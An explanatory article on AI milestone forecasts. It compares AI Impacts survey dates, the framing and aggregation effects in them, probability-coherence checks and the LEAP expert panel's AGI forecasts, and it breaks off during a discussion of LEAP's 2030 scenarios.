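# Do forecasts of major AI milestones agree with one another?

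## What does it mean for AI forecasts to be consistent?

A forecast of an AI milestone is the probability that AI will reach a defined level of ability, or have a defined effect on the world, by some date. The best-known milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that can do most of the mental work people do, though forecasters define it differently. AI Impacts, a research project that surveys AI researchers, uses a demanding milestone called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

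Published dates for these milestones can be far apart. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the 50% date for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND (language models drafted most of its text, and the authors checked it). The nine-year gap doesn't yet show that the two groups disagree. Metaculus settles its question by its own written criteria, which Sarma and colleagues consider a lower bar than many definitions of AGI, and one would expect AI to clear a lower bar sooner.

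### One forecast, several ways to state it

Suppose a forecaster, Vera, gives a 10% chance that AI will be able to do all the coding work of a software company by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2034 and a 90% chance by the end of 2050. These are three points on her cumulative distribution, a curve whose height in any year is the probability she gives that the milestone has arrived by then. Her median date is 2034, the year in which the curve crosses 50%. Her "probability by 2030" is the curve's height at 2030.

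Vera gave no figure for 2030, so a reader has to interpolate between her answers of 10% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2034. A straight line between them rises 6.7 percentage points a year and gives about 23% by the end of 2030. If one assumes instead that the milestone has the same chance of arriving in each of those years, provided it hasn't arrived already, the figure is 26%. Her answers alone only place it between 10% and 50%.

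A median date alone gives even less information about a forecast. Another forecaster could share Vera's median of 2034 but put the 10% date at 2032, which would mean a probability of less than 10% for 2030. The two forecasters would have quite different views about the late 2020s, but comparing their medians would not show the difference.

Some forecasters think the milestone may never arrive. If a forecaster gives that a 20% chance, the curve levels off at 80%, so the forecast has no 90% date. Such forecasts are often reported as a median "if it happens", which is easy to misread. If this conditional median is 2040, the unconditional probability by 2040 is half of 80%, or 40%, and the unconditional median is later.

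A group's forecast is commonly the middle answer among its members. If five people have median dates of 2029, 2031, 2034, 2045 and 2090, the group's median is 2034. It would still be 2034 if the last person had said 2500.

### Where the figures come from

One-off surveys put a questionnaire to a large group of people chosen for their knowledge. AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls the series the largest and longest-running of its kind. The organisers write to every author they can reach from six leading AI publication venues and pay respondents $50, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents who finish the questionnaire receive the same amount however carefully they answer. About 10% of the people invited to the latest round replied. Portfolio reports that the organisers think the survey probably under-represents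 staff of the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to build the mailing list.

A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which compares experts with members of the public and with superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. Some of the questions in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* resolve at the end of 2026, so members build up a record that others can check. This format favours people who follow the field closely between rounds. It leaves out anyone the organisers didn't pick and anyone unwilling to answer questionnaires for years.

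Participants on forecasting platforms and prediction markets, such as Metaculus and Manifold, enter probabilities or place bets and can revise them as news arrives. They earn points or money for accuracy only once a question resolves, so each question needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. "Reaching AGI" is too vague to settle, so the platforms have to replace it with something narrower. Sarma and colleagues think these narrower definitions probably make platform dates earlier than survey dates. They also see a weakness in markets on distant events, where a bettor's money is locked in until the question resolves, few people trade, and a rich participant can push the price. Participants choose whether to take part, so technologists may be overrepresented.

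Trend modellers start from a measured quantity, such as the computing power used to train the largest models or the length of task that an AI system can finish unaided. They extend it forward to a level that they equate with the milestone. They value a close fit to past data and assumptions that others can inspect. The weak point is usually the claim that reaching the level amounts to reaching the milestone. Sarma and colleagues note that in models that compare computers with the human brain, a modest change to one uncertain input can move the resulting date by decades. They add that few people build such models and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. Simple extrapolation also doesn't account for a sudden breakthrough or a plateau.

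Finally, staff of AI companies, from chief executives to individual researchers, give dates in essays, interviews and talks. They see unreleased models and internal measurements that outsiders don't, but they also have a commercial interest in the answer. The firms with the boldest dates are often those that invest most, and Sarma and colleagues warn against counting the investment as independent confirmation of the dates. These statements also leave out outsiders, whose views may differ systematically. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development explosively. Twenty-five interviews are too few to say whether inside knowledge or self-selection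 accounts for the difference.

### Three tests

AI forecasts can be consistent in three ways. They agree when different sources give similar probabilities to the same event. One source's forecasts are coherent when its probabilities fit together under the rules of probability. Forecasts fit the evidence when they are compatible with how earlier forecasts turned out and with current measurements of AI progress.

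A set of forecasts can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the invented figures below, six sources each give the probability of reaching two milestones by 2030. The easier milestone is AI that can do all the coding at a software company, and the harder one is AI that can do all the company's work, including the coding.

| Invented sources | All the coding by 2030 | All the work by 2030 |
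|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 30% and 30% | 40% and 40% |
| 3 and 4 | 20% and 80% | 10% and 60% |
| 5 and 6 | 5% and 5% | 2% and 2% |

Sources 1 and 2 agree perfectly, but both are incoherent because they rate AI doing all the work as more likely than AI doing all the coding, which is part of that work. Sources 3 and 4 are each coherent but disagree strongly with each other. Sources 5 and 6 are each coherent and agree with each other. If an AI system became able to do all the coding in 2027, that would be evidence against Sources 5 and 6, which gave it a 5% chance, but it wouldn't be decisive, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. If they had given 5% to each of ten unrelated milestones and six had arrived, bad luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

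Forecasts can be checked for agreement only if they are about the same event, which can be hard to ensure. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A capability can exist in a laboratory well before firms deploy it, and firms can deploy it well before it affects the wider economy. Small differences in a question matter too. In a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the LEAP panel, a reader objected that the summary had misreported one result. The question had asked what panel members would say about the speed of progress, but the summary presented the answers as probabilities of slow or rapid progress.

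### The rules of probability

Researchers can test forecasts for coherence without waiting until 2030 to see whether they were right. They already do this with forecasts that AI systems produce, for example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). The same coherence rules apply to human forecasters, and three of these rules matter most for AI milestones.

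- The probability of reaching a milestone by a date cannot fall as the date moves later. Someone who gives 30% by 2030 must give at least 30% by 2035.
- A harder milestone cannot be likelier than an easier one that it contains. Someone who gives 20% to "all the coding" can give at most 20% to "all the work, coding included".
- P(E) = P(E|C)P(C) + P(E|not C)P(not C), where P(E|C) is the probability of E if C is true. With a 60% chance that investment in AI keeps growing, a 50% chance of the milestone if it does and 10% if it doesn't, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 34%.

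The rule about harder milestones applies only when achieving the harder one includes achieving the easier one. A robot that can cook in any kitchen may seem harder to build than a program that proves a famous theorem, but neither achievement includes the other, so a forecaster can consistently predict that the robot will come first.

The formula for P(E) applies to conditional forecasts, which hold only if some stated assumption is true. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues, 2025) reports survey dates for HLMI on the condition that science continues undisrupted. To get an unconditional probability from them, a reader must also estimate the chance of disruption and its effect on the milestone. If disruption has a 10% chance and would rule out the milestone by the date in question, a conditional probability of 50% becomes an unconditional 45%.

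A more basic requirement is that two wordings of the same event should get the same probability. When they don't, the difference is a framing effect. AI Impacts looks for these effects by randomly assigning respondents to different wordings, and its FAQ lists inconsistency across framings among the survey's most serious limitations. Each respondent sees only some of the wordings, so the group's forecasts can be inconsistent without any respondent contradicting themselves.

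Group medians can violate the rules of probability even when each member's forecasts obey them. Suppose three people all think that milestone E cannot happen without condition C. They put the chance of C at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance of E given C at 10%, 50% and 90%, so their chances of E are 9%, 25% and 9%. The group's medians are 50% for C, 50% for E given C, and 9% for E, but multiplying the first two medians gives 25%. Inconsistent medians are therefore a reason to check the individual answers before concluding that any forecaster was inconsistent.

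### Calibration and the Brier score

Once events have resolved, we can judge how good the forecasts were. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of x% happen about x% of the time. The Brier score, a broader measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

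*Calibeating* (2022) contrasts two forecasters to show why calibration isn't enough. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 50% every day, and the other says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is off by 0.5 every day, for a Brier score of 0.5² = 0.25, while the second gets a perfect 0. Someone could likewise be calibrated about AI milestones but unhelpful, if they knew roughly how many arrive on time but nothing about which ones.

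The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) gives the example of a person who believes an event has a 60% chance of happening. If they report 60%, their expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Reporting 90% instead would raise it to 0.33.

Incoherent forecasts are also less accurate than they could be. Sources 1 and 2 above gave 30% to all the coding and 40% to all the work. Replacing both numbers with 35% lowers the sum of the squared errors in every case that can occur: from 0.25 to 0.245 if neither milestone arrives, from 0.85 to 0.845 if both arrive, and from 0.65 to 0.545 if only the coding milestone arrives. The same is true of incoherent forecasts in general. For each one, some other forecast has a smaller error whatever happens, a kind of result the statistician Bruno de Finetti was the first to study.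 Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, and plenty of coherent forecasts are also badly wrong.

When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, no AGI forecast had resolved, so none could be scored. Forecasters do have a record on smaller questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a model will pass a given test score by a given year. Good calibration on those questions may not carry over to a vaguely defined event many years away. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the systems, or to superforecasters, who know how to forecast.

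## What do surveys of AI researchers say, and how far does the wording change the answer?

The latest AI Impacts survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, asked some researchers about every task and others about every occupation. Those asked about tasks gave a 50% date of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while those asked about occupations gave a 50% date of 2098. According to Portfolio, the organisers don't know why the dates are 56 years apart, though they think the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. Because the two questions describe nearly the same achievement, quoting either date alone as what AI researchers expect would be a mistake.

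### How the survey works

In 2012 and 2013, before the AI Impacts series began, Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, and they reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The AI Impacts organisers select people by where they published in the previous year, rather than choosing experts themselves. In 2016 and 2022 they used only NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and the researchers from the new venues held similar views to the rest.

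| Round | Respondents | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 50% date for every occupation (FAOL) | Gap in years (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

FAOL stands for full automation of labor. For the 2024 round the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. They then removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Some sources give the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, including AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which reported the preliminary results.

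*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the method and covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The organisers keep the questions almost identical between rounds, so most of that account should hold for 2024 too. They give each respondent a random subset of the questions to keep the questionnaire short. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the FAOL question.

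Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The analysts fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points. They then average all the curves year by year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

In the 2023 survey, the averaged curves reached a 10% probability by 2027 for HLMI, but only by 2037 for FAOL. A straight line between the published 10% and 50% dates for HLMI gives about 16% by 2030, when FAOL must still be below 10%. So the wording also affects forecasts for the late 2020s, although the difference looks less dramatic there than a gap of several decades.

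Respondents also forecast when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. Each person answered for four tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. These included folding laundry, writing songs that listeners couldn't tell from a real hit artist's, and coding a whole payment-processing website. Respondents expected mathematics to take longer. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists 22 years for proving theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years for solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

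The task forecasts changed much less between 2022 and 2023 than the general ones. Of the 32 tasks in both rounds, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. The HLMI forecast moved thirteen years earlier over the same period. Some of this difference is expected because a date ten years away has less room to move earlier than one nearly forty years away. But even as a share of the time remaining, the HLMI forecast moved about three times as far, calculated roughly by taking ten years as typical for the tasks. Researchers seem to have revised their view of AI in general more than their views of the particular things it might do.

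### Every task or every occupation

HLMI requires unaided machines to be able to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", and FAOL requires the same for every occupation. Both definitions exclude cases in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." If respondents followed the instructions, slow adoption by employers, protective laws and customers' preference for humans shouldn't explain the gap.

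In every round of the survey, the forecast date for FAOL is more than half a century later than the one for HLMI. It's hard to see how the gap could be that long. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as giving injections, noticing that a patient is getting worse and calming a frightened relative. If machines could do and coordinate all of these tasks better and more cheaply than people, there would be little left in the job that a person could do better. Grace and colleagues say that reaching HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already arrived or is close.

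According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the organisers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two questions. Each group had hundreds of people, so chance differences between the groups couldn't plausibly account for the 69-year gap.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". People answering about FAOL could allow for wars and other catastrophes, which would make their dates later.

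This can't explain much of the gap, as a rough calculation from the 2023 dates shows. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives 30% by 2037, the year by which they gave FAOL a 10% chance. If a disruption ruled out the milestone altogether, respondents would have to think one was two-thirds likely by 2037 to lower the 30% to 10%. Very few people can have been that pessimistic about science over the next fourteen years.

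The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before respondents gave a date for FAOL, they gave dates for the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. Someone who has just estimated 80 years for that occupation can hardly then say that all occupations will be automatable in 25. No such questions came before the HLMI question, so respondents may well have thought about typical tasks, even though "every task" includes the hardest ones.

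Two other results fit this explanation. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, which asked about fixed shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of AI that could automate 90% of those tasks in 25 years, and 99% of them in 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% doubled the wait, so people who think about those last tasks should give later dates. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years away, three years later than the date for machines that beat humans at every task. The gap is small enough to be noise, and different people answered the two questions, but it's what one would see if the HLMI respondents weren't thinking about the hardest tasks.

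Respondents may also have taken "task" and "occupation" to mean different kinds of work. "Task" can suggest something short and well defined, like translating a page or reading a scan, while "occupation" suggests responsibility, physical work and years of dealing with unusual situations. If so, the two groups were forecasting different events, and the gap between their forecasts wouldn't be a framing effect.

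The survey can't separate these explanations, because the two sets of questions differ in all of these ways at once. The organisers would have to change one thing at a time. For example, they could put the no-disruption clause before the FAOL question for some respondents, or ask others about the four occupations before HLMI. Even if the order proved to be responsible, that wouldn't show whether HLMI forecasts are too early because people forget the hard cases or FAOL forecasts are too late because people dwell on them.

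Grace and colleagues also estimated the date a third way, by asking researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance their own area had made since they started working in it. If a researcher thought their area had made a third of that progress in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But each person answered for a single area, such as image recognition, while both milestones depend on the slowest area, which weakens the projection's support for the HLMI date.

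The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts has narrowed in the last two rounds, from 104 years to 69 and then to 56. Both milestones are also now forecast to arrive sooner, and the gap has shrunk roughly in proportion. In 2023 FAOL was 3.9 times as far from the survey date as HLMI, and in 2024 it was 4.1 times as far (calculated from the published dates), which suggests that the disagreement is not going away.

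News coverage usually leads with the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). When AI Impacts released its 2022 results, it noted that its own headline forecast was biased because it left out full automation of labor (FAOL), for which respondents had given much later dates in 2016.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organisers ask all their timing questions in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability that it will have arrived by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. Half of the respondents get each format and keep it for the whole survey.

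In 2023, respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years (by about 2040) in the fixed-probabilities format and within 34 years (by about 2057) in the fixed-years format. The published date of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

This result is much easier to interpret than the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The event, the definition and the pool of respondents are all the same, so the difference must come from the format, making this a framing effect in the strict sense. The effect is also large. Switching formats moved the date by 17 years, more than the 13 years it moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

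We can only guess why the format matters so much, but neither format is clearly neutral. Asking for the year by which a milestone is 90% likely assumes that there is such a year, so people who doubt the milestone will ever arrive have no good way to answer. Asking for the probability that it will arrive within 10 years may encourage cautious people to give a low number.

Researchers' predicted dates moved earlier from 2022 to 2023 even when the question format was held constant. Grace and colleagues compared only respondents given the fixed-probabilities format and found a shift that was very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0001). Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the 2022 figure of 37 years for both formats combined. The survey is therefore better evidence of which way researchers' forecasts are moving than of the exact year they now predict.

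### From thousands of answers to one date

The analysts' own choices also affect the result. Suppose three invented respondents have the following probabilities for the same milestone.

| Invented data | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 60% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Ben | 6% | 25% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Carl | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 45% |
| Mean of the three | 12% | 29% | 45% | 55% | 78% |
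| Median of the three | 6% | 25% | 50% | 65% | 90% |

The median reaches 50% in 2050, and the mean reaches it around 2055. If Carl decides the milestone will never arrive, the median stays where it is, but the mean reaches 50% around 2058. Unlike the median, the mean takes account of how extreme people's views are. Which is better depends on whether one thinks the people with extreme views know something relevant.

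The choice matters even more for early dates. The mean probability for 2030 is twice the median because Ana's 30% pulls it up. The AI Impacts survey uses means, so its 2023 figure of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 doesn't imply that a typical researcher gave 10%. The average would have been the same if one researcher in five had said 50% and the rest had said 0%.

The fitted curves add some uncertainty of their own. A fourth invented respondent, Dora, had the fixed-years format and gave 4% within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 30% within 50. She didn't say when the probability reaches 50%, so that date has to come from the curve. Two of the standard curves for waiting times, the Weibull and the lognormal, can both pass through her last two answers, but the Weibull reaches 50% after 82 years and the lognormal after 94. Both come within a percentage point of her first answer, so her answers give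 little reason to prefer one to the other. A gamma curve, like the other two, eventually climbs towards 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks the milestone may never happen.

FAOL is more exposed to this problem than HLMI. The last date in the fixed-years format was usually 50 years ahead, which for the 2023 respondents meant 2073, but the published 50% date for FAOL was 2116. If the FAOL question used the usual dates, the half of respondents who were given this format never gave a probability for any year near 2116.

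In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, treating the HLMI and FAOL answers as forecasts of the same thing, the automation of all tasks or occupations. His short summary gives a 20% chance of this by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% point is 2073. He advises against quoting the 50% year alone, since giving two points on the curve at least shows readers that the researchers are unsure. He also wants fuller summaries to show how far the experts disagree, using the range that covers the middle half of their answers. An averaged curve can't show this, because it can be flat either when every respondent is unsure or when confident respondents contradict one another.

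Pooling the two questions can't be the only reason Adamczewski's dates are so late. In the survey's own curves for 2023, the probability by 2047 was 50% for HLMI and at least 10% for FAOL, so a plain average would be at least 30%. His figure for 2048 is 20%. The way he fitted or combined the individual answers must also have made a difference, which shows how much an analyst's choices can change the result from the same data. The reanalysis code is open source, so others can try different choices.

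Pooling the HLMI and FAOL dates makes sense only if both terms describe the same event, which depends on the argument about tasks and occupations. If they do, the survey measured one belief twice, and there is no good reason to discard either answer. Otherwise, the pooled date doesn't forecast anything the respondents had in mind. The definitions as written seem more likely to describe one event, so 2048 to 2103 is a fairer summary of the 2023 survey than 2047 alone. That range is probably too late to summarize current opinion, because the HLMI date moved five years earlier in the 2024 round and the FAOL date moved eighteen years earlier.

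### Who answered, and when

These dates reflect only the views of the people who replied, and most of those invited didn't. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, argued that many researchers aren't worried about AI risk, may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently. The comment was mainly about the survey's questions on risk, but people who didn't reply might also have given different dates. For example, if the 10% who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 on average, and the other 90% would have given it 30%, the average for everyone invited would be 32%.

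AI Impacts replies that the response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but lower rates for long invitation lists, with about 10% expected for more than 20,000 invitations. A similar survey of AI researchers got 4%. These comparisons show that the organisers didn't do a bad job of recruiting, but the people who didn't reply may still think differently from those who did.

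The invitation to the 2023 survey described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people couldn't easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions about risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit partway through because they disliked the questions.

The organisers also looked up the backgrounds of people who didn't respond. Women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who did their undergraduate degree in Asia replied at 84% of the overall rate, and those who replied expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for their lower response rate would make the survey's date slightly earlier.

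These checks make a large bias less likely, but they detect only differences that show up in someone's background. A researcher who thinks all forecasts of human-level AI are silly could have the same background as a colleague who enjoys making them. AI Impacts' most persuasive check is that respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or a similarly bad outcome as everyone else. That is quite good evidence against bias in the risk figures, but much weaker evidence about the dates.

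Non-response is also a poor explanation for the wording effects. The organisers drew both groups at random from the same pool of willing people, so anything unusual about that pool should affect both. The dates themselves could still be off by years in either direction.

A higher response rate wouldn't fix every problem. Sarma and colleagues point out that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. People who doubt that AI has much of a future are presumably less likely to make a career of it. The choice of venue can also affect the answers. In the 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, people at a conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at two general AI conferences. AI Impacts invites authors from broad venues, and in 2023 it got similar answers from old and new venues, which suggests that its results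 don't depend much on which venues it picks.

The shortage of researchers from the leading AI companies probably makes the survey's dates later than they would otherwise be. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. This evidence is indirect, because it compares staff with the public rather than with academics, and it covers only one company. Even adding company researchers in proportion to their numbers might not change an average over many thousands of authors much. People who want company researchers' views to count for more usually think those researchers know more, which is an argument about expertise rather than sampling.

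The age of the answers is a more serious problem. Respondents filled in the latest questionnaire in December 2024, and the results came out 21 months later. The forecast date for HLMI moved by thirteen years in a shorter period, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, so the same researchers might not still say 2042 in October 2026. AI Impacts sensibly asks readers to treat all its dates as rough estimates.

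Comparing rounds is also difficult because the respondents aren't the same each time, so some of a change may come from who replied rather than from anyone changing their mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey of 296 researchers that went back to people from the 2016 round, apparently a first for AI forecasts. Repeating this follow-up now would show how much individual researchers' forecasts have changed since ChatGPT.

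A more recent but much smaller poll may show how opinion has changed. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Of the researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. In total, 66% thought that AGI already exists or will by about October 2031. Yet 52.4% of those polled said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

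These figures can't be compared directly with 2042. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That definition leaves out physical work and doesn't require machines to be cheaper than people or better at every task. Respondents also chose a period instead of giving probabilities, so 66% is the share who expect AGI by 2031, not the probability they assign to it. With about a hundred respondents, the margin of error would be around nine percentage points even if they were a random sample. Researchers may well have become more confident since December 2024, but this poll also used a definition that is easier to meet, and its results don't separate the two effects.

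## What do standing panels of experts and superforecasters say?

In spring 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. Superforecasters on the same panel gave 2047. Both groups used a demanding definition of AGI and forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as when it will exist.

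The Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP since June 2025, sending the panel new questions roughly every month. Because it surveys the same people repeatedly, it can see who has changed their mind.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel after three surveys, or waves. By then, 339 experts had completed at least one wave: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute weights these four groups equally when it reports a figure for "experts", so the policy group doesn't count for more because it is larger.

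The organisers wanted the sort of expert policymakers would consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, staff of AI companies and researchers at think tanks. The panel is much less academic than the AI Impacts sample, and 20 of its members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

The panel also has 60 superforecasters, most of whom earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. About 1,400 members of the public take part too. The institute recruited them largely from people who had put a lot of effort into its earlier studies, and it weights their answers to match the US population on age, income, party and other characteristics. The weighting can't correct for selecting diligent participants,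 so LEAP's public sample may be better informed than the US public as a whole.

Of the roughly 4,000 experts eventually on the institute's recruitment lists, only 280 (7%, calculated) had completed a survey. The rest of the 339 seem to have joined by other routes, such as a colleague's recommendation. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Staff of the leading AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to bring both groups close to their shares of those invited, and this hardly changes the results. But giving more weight to the lab employees who joined won't correct the results if those who declined think differently.

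Experts earn $2,000 for a year of surveys, superforecasters $1,000, and members of the public $8 per survey. The institute adds prizes for accuracy and uses scoring rules under which people do best by reporting what they believe. The prizes help with questions that resolve within a year or two, but they do little for a question about AGI, because nobody will know for decades whether a forecast of 2050 was accurate.

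Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words of rationales in the first three waves. Human and AI judges award further prizes for the best ones. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, so their answers are more considered than those most questionnaires get. The effort may also discourage people from taking part, as the number of experts who finished fell by 23% between the first and second waves, though by only 4% between the second and third.

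### AGI by majority vote

The institute asked about AGI in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this question, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that such a person does. The yardstick is how well people did these jobs in 2025.
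- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The word "every" makes this definition hard to meet. An AI that beat nearly all programmers, accountants and lawyers would not qualify if good negotiators could still outdo it on a fifth of their work. In other respects the definition is more lenient than the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the AI Impacts milestone, which includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the LEAP milestone as beating "the top human performance", which would be a higher bar than the 90th percentile, so the result is best quoted with the full definition.

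The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, under the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

Quoting 2050 alone leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the chance that it does by the chance of each date if it does gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two reaches 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of the products. The published numbers imply only that the experts' chance of AGI by 2030 should be below 20%, and presumably well below it.

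A majority vote of the panel gives the question a definite answer, which is useful because no test covers every non-physical occupation and people will probably still be arguing about whether AGI has arrived long after some company has announced it. But panelists then have to forecast their colleagues' judgment as well as the technology. A panelist who expects the technology in 2045, and thinks most of the panel will need five years to accept it, should answer 2050. One who thinks the panel will be easily impressed should give a date earlier than when they expect the technology to arrive.

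It's also unclear who would vote. The institute has committed to running LEAP until at least 2028, so the panel may no longer exist in 2050, and panelists who give that date may be imagining different voters. None of this matters much for the long-range dates, because a lag of two or three years is small next to the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates. It would matter much more for a forecast about 2030.

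### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

In its first wave, in the summer of 2025, LEAP asked experts about three levels that AI might have reached by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, though more slowly than people and with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The moderate scenario lies in between. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate (calculated).

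The institute originally reported that experts saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, but it had asked them to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, pointed out the discrepancy in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* and also criticized the scenarios themselves.

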